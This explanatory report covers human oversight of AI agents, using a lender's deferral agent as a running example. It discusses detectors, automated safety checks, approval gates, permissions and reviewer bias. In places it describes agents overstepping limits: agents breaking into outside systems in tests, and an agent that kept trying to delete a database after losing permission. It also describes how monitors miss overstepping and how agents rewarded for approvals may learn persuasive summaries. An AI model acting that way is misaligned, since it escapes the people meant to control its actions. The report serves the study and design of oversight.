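A detector is a separate program that flags requests unlike those the agent handles well. It could be a short list of rules, such as one that flags joint loans involving a recent bereavement, or a model that compares each request with past ones. Because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment, it can catch cases where the agent is confident and wrong.

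Suppose the lender's detector flags 80% of unusual requests and 5% of ordinary ones. Staff would then review 725 cases a month, 240 unusual and 485 ordinary. The agent gets 15% of unusual requests and 1% of ordinary ones wrong, so staff would see about 36 errors in the unusual cases and 5 in the ordinary ones, or about 41 of the agent's 142. A random sample of 725 cases would contain about 10 errors.

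| Cases sent to staff | Number | Errors among them | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000 | 142 | 1,000 |
| Random sample | 725 | 10 | 73 |
| Detector | 725 | 41 | 73 |
| Perfect detector of unusual requests | 300 | 45 | 30 |

With the detector, staff see about four times as many errors per hour as they would with random checking. But 101 errors still go through, 92 of them in ordinary requests. Even a perfect detector of unusual requests would reach only 45 errors, because most of the agent's mistakes are in ordinary ones. The requests staff review contain 41 errors, but staff won't notice all of them.

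The calculation also assumes that the detector is equally good at flagging the requests the agent gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If the 60 unusual requests the detector misses are the strangest ones, the agent may get far more than nine of them wrong.

Two thirds of the flagged requests are ordinary, so cutting false alarms would save a lot of work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company reduced them for its coding agent, using a detector that looks for dangerous actions rather than unusual requests. A fast first stage, tuned to be cautious, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of the agent overstepping what the user wanted. A slower second stage then reasons about the actions the first one flagged. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but the share of missed cases rose to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 such cases to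 test on, so the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The lender would face the same trade-off. If a second check cleared 80% of the ordinary requests that the detector had flagged and wrongly cleared 10% of the unusual ones, staff would review 313 cases in 31 hours instead of 725 in 73 hours. They would see 33 errors instead of 41. The second check looks worthwhile, especially if the lender uses some of the saved time for other checks.

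Anthropic's detector reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. This design may be useful to other deployers. A lender's detector, for example, could read the borrower's file without the agent's argument for refusing the loan.

### Checking a random sample

Random checking is an inefficient way to find errors, but it is the only one of these methods that can find any kind of error, including those nobody expected. It also shows how well the other methods are working. In the example, the 9,275 requests that the detector doesn't flag have an error rate of about 1.1%. If staff checked 100 of them at random each month, they would spend ten hours a month and find about one error each time. After a year they would have an estimate of the error rate accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points, and roughly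 13 examples of errors the detector missed.

A sample that small will probably miss rare problems. If the agent makes a particular serious mistake in one of every 10,000 requests, checking 1,200 requests a year gives only an 11% chance of seeing it that year. The lender shouldn't rely on sampling to catch a mistake it couldn't tolerate even once.

### Letting the agent ask

The agent can also stop partway through a task to ask for help. This can prevent an early mistake from affecting later steps, unlike a confidence rating given at the end.

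Some agents already stop to ask the user fairly often. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%) and seeking approval for an action (11%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The study also relied on Claude for its classifications.

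The weakness is that an agent has to notice a problem before it can ask about it. An agent that takes an empty search result at face value, for instance, has no reason to ask. Models also vary a lot in how readily they stop, as the hiring scenarios showed. If a lender changes its model, the number of questions may fall sharply, but that doesn't show that the new model needs less help.

### Whether a person would do better

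All these methods look for cases where the agent might be wrong. But handing over a case helps only if the person is more likely than the agent to get it right. Researchers call the problem of choosing whether the agent or the person should decide "learning to defer". *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, who wanted to make people and models more accurate and fairer together, and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who treated the prediction and the decision to hand over as one problem.

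A simple version of the rule is to hand over a case when:

(agent's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of review

Suppose an officer who decides a request from scratch is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong decision costs $200 and a review costs $5. If the agent is wrong on 15% of unusual requests, having the officer decide them saves an average of $20 each before the cost of review, so the review is worthwhile. If the agent is wrong on only 1% of ordinary requests, handing them to the officer would make outcomes worse even if the officer's time were free. The calculation changes if the officer checks the agent's work instead of starting from scratch, because two readers may catch more errors than one. But the assumption that people decide better than the machine needs testing, an objection that Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon's cloud business,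 made in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025).

Staff also have limited time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis doesn't cover experts who become unavailable or change their behaviour. This gap is serious in practice because unusual cases tend to arrive together. If a flood raised the lender's unusual requests from 300 a month to 1,500 while total requests stayed the same, the detector would flag 1,625 cases and the monthly review time would rise from 73 hours to 163.

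The escalation rule should therefore say what happens when nobody is free. If the agent goes ahead after a time limit, borrowers lose the safeguard in the month when they most need it. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code instead stops and asks the user, or shuts down if there is no user to ask. The lender's agent could leave the request open and suspend any late fee until an officer replies.

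### How confidence thresholds can widen gaps between groups

A threshold that lowers the overall error rate can leave some groups further behind. Suppose that over a year the lender gets 1,000 unusual requests from recent immigrants and 1,000 from other borrowers. The agent gets 20% of the immigrants' requests wrong and 10% of the others', and it sends staff the 200 requests from each group in which it has least confidence:

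| | Recent immigrants | Other borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the threshold | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Errors among the 200 sent to staff | 60 | 80 |
| Errors among the 800 the agent decides | 140 (17.5%) | 20 (2.5%) |

Across both groups, the threshold lowers the error rate in the agent's own decisions from 15% to 10%, but immigrants go from being twice as likely as other borrowers to get a wrong decision from the agent to seven times as likely. This is because the agent's confidence is low in most of the cases it gets wrong for other borrowers, but often high when it is wrong about immigrants.

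Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found in five datasets of images and text that withholding a model's less confident predictions can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. They raised the confidence threshold below which predictions were withheld and measured the accuracy of the rest. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the threshold rose.

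The cause was misleading shortcuts in the training data. For example, doctors usually treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the ones who most need a diagnosis. A confidence threshold removes only low-confidence predictions. If many of a group's confident predictions are wrong, raising the threshold increases the share of errors among the group's remaining predictions.

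Jones and colleagues also found that thresholds improved accuracy for every group when they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups. This remedy requires knowing each person's group during training, and a lender that rents its model can't retrain it this way.

These were small models making single predictions, so the result doesn't establish how a current agent will behave, but later work gives reasons to keep checking. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so a system may also decline to decide their cases more often. The lender's borrowers in those groups would then wait longer, though they might also get a more careful decision.

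Some systems pass such checks. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined software that predicts how school students will answer questions and hands over the 20% of predictions it is least sure about. The software handed over 19–22% of predictions for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. The rate varied more with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes this variation to differences in difficulty rather than unfairness.

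### Checking a threshold for unequal effects

For each group, the lender needs to know what share of requests goes to staff and how often the agent is wrong about the rest. The lender can get the share from the logs. Measuring the error rate requires correct answers to compare the agent's decisions against, which can come from the test cases or from the random sample that staff check.

In the example, 20% of each group's requests went to staff, so looking only at that share would have missed the problem. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that the shares will be equal at every threshold only if the confidence scores have the same distribution in every group. It also notes that equal shares don't imply equal accuracy. The lender should calculate both figures at several thresholds, since a gap can be small at one and large at another.

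One response to a gap between groups is to set a separate threshold for each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to keep every group's error rate below a limit. The drawback is that a group with more errors has a larger share of its cases handed to a person, so the paper recommends monitoring both the error rate and the share handed over. A lender would also need to know each borrower's group and use it to choose which cases a person reviews, which raises legal questions.

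Checks on broad groups can miss a problem in a smaller one. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises most existing methods for checking only broad groups. A threshold might work equally well for men and women, and for immigrants and others, but badly for immigrant women with joint loans. The lender will rarely have enough of their requests to measure this. It could send staff every unusual request with a short credit history, whatever the borrower's background, if the agent tends to be overconfident about those requests.

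*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that in lending, the pattern of which cases go to a human reviewer could leak demographic information. For example, if most of the cases in the manual queue come from one community, a colleague who can see only the queue may be able to guess a borrower's background.

### The dispute over approval gates

Some people want a person to approve every consequential action before an agent takes it. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, argues that companies have given too little thought to when a person must take part in a decision rather than just hear about it. Bolling's main example is a series of OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems during security tests. Those break-ins are quite different from an unintended error in a loan decision, but the argument for requiring approval first applies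 to both, because reviewers can only record an irreversible action once the agent has taken it.

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, disagrees. In a June 2026 interview with The Register, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compared approving an agent's actions to answering alarms in an emergency room. A nurse runs to every alarm on the first day but responds less well after weeks of false ones, and eventually somebody misses a real emergency. He said people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

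Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, accepts the psychological argument but notes that Amazon sells AI services and will sell more if customers don't have to review every action. Yet according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for its own AI-assisted software changes after a series of outages, although it maintained that only one outage directly involved AI tools. This is consistent with Amazon's criticism of human oversight, because a senior engineer studying a proposed change is doing something different from a user clicking through prompts.

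The best data on those prompts come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. The 97% figure alone doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention, since even a perfect reviewer of all the lender's decisions would approve 98.6% of them.

A better test of human oversight is whether people stop a clearly wrong action. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six that the check allowed,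 so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a loan officer who is accountable for a loan might do better. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent runs longer without interruptions. But the detection rate of 13.6% would have to rise a lot before frequent prompts could count as a strong safeguard.

Anthropic also has weaker evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

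Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. In the earlier autonomy study, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

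When the agent presented a whole plan, however, users rejected it 39% of the time. This suggests that people engage more when they are asked less often and about something they have an opinion on. The 39% isn't a detection rate, because some users no doubt just preferred another approach.

Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require approval of every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

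The supporters are right about rare, irreversible actions. If the lender's agent proposes closing twenty loans a month, an officer can study each one for six minutes and finish in two hours. The critics are right about long streams of mostly correct decisions. The 3,000 refusals are harder to handle because they matter too much to accept without review, but nobody has time to study them all closely. A detector can reduce the number that need close study, and the lender can also make each wrong refusal less harmful.

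### Permissions, limits and delays

Narrow permissions make some failures impossible. If the lender's agent can change payment dates but can't close loans, nobody has to watch for wrongly closed loans. Brandwine says Amazon combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum level of access for each agent and narrower permissions for each task. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the network company Extreme Networks recommends giving agents access that expires and increasing their autonomy in steps, starting with agents that can only make suggestions.

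A blocked agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. Brandwine has seen agents that were asked to upgrade a database decide to delete and recreate it, and keep trying after losing permission to delete it. Explaining why the action wasn't allowed worked much better, he said. The lender should both remove the permission and explain why, because an explanation may fail and a missing permission alone gives the agent no guidance on what to do next.

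Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't prevent bad judgement within those limits. For example, an agent whose job includes refusing deferrals can refuse someone who should get one. People still have to decide what the agent may do and find the mistakes it makes while doing it.

Spending limits can cap the damage from a single action or from many combined. A limit of $500 per deferral won't stop an agent from wrongly granting a thousand deferrals of $400, so the lender also needs a daily limit. When the agent reaches it, someone has to check whether the agent is faulty or the day is busy. These limits don't protect people the agent wrongly turns away, so the lender could set a similar alarm for an unusual number of refusals.

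Delaying some decisions gives people time to step in without having to approve every one. The agent could grant deferrals at once but hold refusals for a day while the detector and the officers check them. The delay helps only if somebody does check the refusals. A borrower whose payment is due tomorrow also can't wait a day, but the lender could treat the payment as deferred until the refusal is final.

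Reversible actions need less checking. Claude Code can edit files inside a user's project without approval because the user can review the changes and restore the old version. How easily the lender can undo a refusal depends partly on its own rules. A refusal is much easier to undo if the lender waits two weeks before charging a late fee or reporting a missed payment to a credit bureau, but someone still has to discover the mistake within that time.

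Automated checks can do much of the routine approval. Some are simple programs. One, for example, could count a borrower's earlier deferrals and compare its count with the agent's. Others use a second model, like Anthropic's check or the reviewer agent in OpenAI's Codex. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the Codex reviewer as giving final approval when the coding agent reaches the limit of its permissions.

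A second model can miss the same problems as the first, particularly if both come from the same developer. It also has trouble judging what a user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its checking model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

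A lender faces the same problem when a borrower writes, "do whatever you can to lower my payments". An agent might take that as consent to extend the loan by five years, and an automated check might approve this. A loan officer can phone the borrower and ask whether they want the extension.

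## Making human review catch the agent's errors

The lender's detector sends loan officers 725 cases a month, and the agent has made an error in 41 of them. Each error still reaches the borrower unless an officer notices it. Officers can also introduce errors by overturning any of the other 684 decisions, which were right.

If the officers notice 60% of these errors and overturn 2% of the correct decisions, they remove about 25 errors and add 14, so the month's total falls from 142 to 131. If they notice only 30%, they remove 12 and add 14, so the lender spends 73 hours of staff time and ends up with slightly more errors.

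Review lowers the number of errors only if:

detection rate × wrong decisions > wrongful overturn rate × correct decisions

For the 725 cases, with 2% of correct decisions overturned, the detection rate has to exceed 33%. The condition is harder to meet when errors are rarer:

| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Removed at 60% detection | Added at 2% wrongful overturns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector of unusual requests (300) | 45 | 27 | 5 |
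| Lender's detector (725) | 41 | 25 | 14 |
| All requests (10,000) | 142 | 85 | 197 |

Officers who reviewed every request at these rates would add more than twice as many errors as they removed. Even if they caught all 142 errors, they would add 197 new ones. They would probably overturn a smaller share of correct decisions in ordinary cases than in unusual ones, but if they caught 60% of the errors, that share would have to fall below 0.9% before reviewing every request reduced the total number of errors.

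This count gives all errors equal weight. If a borrower who is wrongly refused a deferral loses far more than the lender loses by granting one in error, officers who lean towards granting may do some good even when the total number of errors rises.

Real reviewers may do worse than these invented ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Loan officers who overturned decisions at those rates would correct 18 errors and introduce 68 new ones. The lender has to measure its own officers' rates, because judging a lesson leaves more room for opinion than applying a loan policy, and disputing a rating is easier than overturning a decision.

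### Reviewers who pass on bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether it leads people to repeat a hiring system's racial bias in their own choices. They recruited 575 people in the United States online and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios from the 528 who provided usable data. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers simulated the system's recommendations so they could set how biased they were.

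Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the recommendations for high-status jobs named only the White candidates, the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates rose from 49% to 90%. When they named only the non-White candidates, it fell to 9%. With milder bias, modelled on real systems, participants' choices were about as biased as the recommendations. The most biased recommendations could shift choices by about 45 percentage points even among participants who rated the recommendations as poor. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

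The 90% figure partly reflects the study's design. In the most biased scenarios, the system recommended both candidates from one group, and participants had to choose three people. Anyone who accepted both recommendations therefore counted as favouring that group, whoever they chose third. The candidates were also equally good, so following the advice did not give the employer weaker candidates in those scenarios.

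Each participant saw the most biased recommendations only once and had no chance to notice a pattern. A loan officer who reads one refusal at a time has the same problem, so someone at the lender needs to compare approvals and overturned decisions across groups of borrowers.

Some participants took a test of their unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates. They selected people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This is weak evidence for relying on bias training.

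People can also pass on bias when they mostly ignore the AI's advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them from the EU's Joint Research Centre, studied this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They showed 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany 12 pairs of applicants each and asked whom they would hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

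About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "fair" model that left both out. The researchers told the last two groups which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models only weakly, and to about the same extent. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, still affected their decisions. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the generic model favoured men and also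 discriminated against Italians. Those who used the fair model showed no gender preference but were still biased over nationality.

The online participants followed the machine more closely than the professionals did, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why. With four minutes and equally good candidates, the online participants may have had less reason to resist than professionals with money at stake. Both results should worry a lender that hopes its officers will filter out bias. The professionals were sceptical, but equally so of the fair and biased models, so their scepticism didn't remove the bias.

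### Reviews that improved the result

In a study of real recruiting, people did partly correct a machine's bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through this list before searching for others, or skip it. The researchers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so that 1 means equal treatment:

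| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| Found by searching after looking at the list | 0.88 |
| All contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list still contacted women and men at different rates, but the gap was smaller than the software alone would have produced. The recruiters chose which lists to use, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The ratios also compare the selected candidates with everyone in the database, not just people qualified for the job.

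Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so the result doesn't show what reviewers do when they can see who belongs to which group, as they could in the two experiments. The recruiters could also look for better candidates themselves, and the most balanced selections came from those searches. A loan officer who can only approve or reject the agent's decision can do less to improve it.

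The clearest gain in accuracy comes from a study of default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 debt-collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely. Court staff there check more than a dozen requirements in about four minutes per case.

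Researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements and supports each recommendation with passages from the case file. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave them 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students randomly assigned the assistant averaged 5.3 percentage points higher accuracy across the requirements and worked 26% faster than students without it. When a creditor had asked for too much money, students with the assistant noticed 94% of the time, compared with 61% for those without it, though each group had only 18 such reviews. Students with the assistant accepted some of its mistakes but caught most.

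Much of this work consisted of finding a date, an address or an amount in a long file. A person can check a passage the assistant points to faster than they could find it themselves. A loan officer counting earlier deferrals could benefit in the same way. But no quotation from the file will settle whether a deferral requested by a spouse who has since died counts against the survivor. The experiment also had no group that received recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed.

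Telling reviewers how biased the AI is may also help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or refuse parole to fictional candidates. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with simulated AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and White candidates was 27 percentage points when the participant decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with the chart added. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

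The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60% of the time and had no bias would show an average gap of about 27 points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions wouldn't distort their results, but the reported gaps are no larger than expected by chance. A test with equal numbers would be more convincing.

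### Reviewing what an agent has done

In all these studies, people reviewed recommendations or ratings. None of the systems carried out a multi-step task and changed something, as the lender's agent does. Two small studies from 2026 did test agents.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks shown on screen. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

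In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory test to check the work, but in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. They investigated a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed the defect. It showed up when a charge was followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Similarly, rereading the agent's summary of a loan case and finding it sensible is only a general check. A loan officer who suspects that the "second" deferral was the bank's own mistake has to look up who recorded it and why.

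Some experienced programmers take the shortcut of treating passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports this from interviews with 17 developers who work with software agents.

A clearer account of the agent's steps may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the twelve completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent estimated the youth ticket price because it couldn't find it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

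The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. People who spotted a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. But accuracy barely changed, with 37 correct judgments out of 48 using the new display and 35 using the ordinary record. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

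Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The display also repeated some of the agent's mistakes. When the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display put a green tick beside that requirement, which looked like a separate check even though it was based only on the agent's own claim.

### Why rare errors are hard to notice

An officer who spent six minutes on each of the lender's requests would come across an error about once every seven hours, or about once every 1.8 hours if they read only the detector's queue. An officer who approved the whole queue without reading it would still be right 94% of the time, and would hear about the other 6% only if a borrower complained.

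A run of correct work may also make people less careful. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. At the lender, officers once decided every deferral request and learned from thousands of ordinary ones what a normal file looks like. Now they see mainly strange cases, and newly hired officers may never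 get that practice with ordinary files.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies especially to AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts and approve by habit. As they stop doing the underlying work, they lose the skills they need to judge it. The problem can then reinforce itself if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, because an agent rewarded for approvals may learn to write confident, simple summaries that tired people accept.

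A lender can make a milder version of this mistake without training anything. If officers detect 30% of the agent's errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct decisions, they overturn 26 of the 725 cases. A manager who counted those 26 as the agent's errors would estimate its error rate in the queue at 3.6%, when it is actually 5.7%. The agent would have been right in more than half of the 26.

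The evidence for lost skills is largely indirect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and people's own reports. It cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show loan officers become worse at reviewing loans. The mechanism is plausible, and the lender could test it by comparing officers' unaided decisions from year to year.

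One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The coding study gives their reply some support, because participants who often used AI agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than those who rarely did. Skill in the underlying work seemed to matter more. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people.

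A second objection is that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that using explanations takes the same attention and judgement that people are losing, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. No display can make up for an exhausting schedule or a reviewer's lack of expertise. The web-browsing study supports their view, while the court study supports the objection, possibly because the court's assistant pointed people to the original documents and the web-browsing display mostly gave a better account of what the agent had done.

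The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers align AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. They also point out that developers often train models on human ratings, which are a poor guide if the raters have stopped paying attention.

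Judging by the lender's figures, the objection seems partly right. If a better agent made only 10 errors in the 725 cases, the same officers would correct 6 of them and introduce 14 new ones. The lender should then send the officers fewer cases. But it could find this out only by continuing to measure both the agent's errors and the officers'.

### A procedure for the lender's 725 cases

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies from research on automation and add a few of their own. They don't test these remedies, but other studies offer evidence on some. The lender could combine several into one procedure, beginning with how it chooses reviewers.

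An officer who reviews refusals shouldn't have a bonus that depends on how many cases the team closes, or report to the manager who promised savings from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues propose this separation, along with removing productivity targets that discourage careful work. Interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues support it indirectly, because professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and the lender should write that guidance down before the first review.

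The officer then reads the file and records a decision before seeing the agent's. This prevents the agent's answer from becoming the starting point for the officer's own. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments on related methods, including one by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021. These methods make people think for themselves before or while they receive AI advice, which can reduce over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may like such systems less.

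Having an officer and the agent decide separately is most useful when the lender investigates their disagreements. Suppose an officer who decides from scratch is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the agent. If the lender used the officer's answers, 36 of the 725 decisions would be wrong, hardly better than the agent's 41. But the officer and the agent would disagree in about 73 cases, including 39 of the agent's errors. If a second officer studied those 73 cases and chose correctly 90% of the time, only about 9 errors would remain. This would take about seven extra hours of work a month.

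That result depends on the errors being independent. The officer and the agent could misread an ambiguous clause in the policy in the same way, and neither would flag the case. The first officer may also need more than six minutes to decide from scratch. If time is short, the lender could use this method for refusals and ordinary review for the rest.

Officers reviewing the agent's decision should see evidence that doesn't come from the agent's account. Ordinary software can fetch the payment history, earlier deferrals and the relevant policy clause directly from the lender's systems. The screen should also show which searches returned nothing. In the court study, software checked that each quotation appeared in the case file before the assistant could use it. This prevents invented quotations, but an assistant can still leave out an important page. The court and web-browsing studies are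 both relevant to this remedy, but neither isolates its effect.

A checklist can direct the officer to specific risks. The law students all had one, with or without the assistant, and Worledge and colleagues think it may have improved both groups' results. With the lender's list, the officer might check who requested each earlier deferral and whether both borrowers on a joint loan are still alive. The lender needs to add to the list regularly from complaints and appeals, because a list written once covers only the errors its writers thought of.

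Review sessions should be short. The 725 cases take about three and a half hours per working day. Four officers could share that in sessions of less than an hour each and spend the rest of the day on other work. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, including between work with and without AI. The evidence for limiting session length is indirect. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, people who had already seen many prompts refused fewer, but that doesn't show how long a loan officer can concentrate.

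The lender can test whether all this works by planting known errors. Each month a manager adds, say, 30 wrongly decided cases to the queue without telling the officers which they are, and makes sure none of these decisions can reach a borrower. Reviewing the extra cases takes three hours. If officers catch 60% of them, one month's result is accurate to within about 18 percentage points, and a year's to within about 5.

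Planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. In the study of teaching videos, experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a test with obvious mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The agent's past errors, with names and dates changed, are a good source. The lender also needs to know how often reviewers wrongly overturn the agent's decisions, which it can measure by having a senior officer recheck every overturned decision. In the example with 60% detection, the officer would recheck about 39 cases a month.

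Planted errors are a well-tested way to measure detection, since several of these experiments depended on them. It is less clear whether they also improve detection. Participants in the coding study fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, but they had also had more practice by then. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their scores. If officers expect to be punished for a missed case, they may overturn more correct decisions to be safe.

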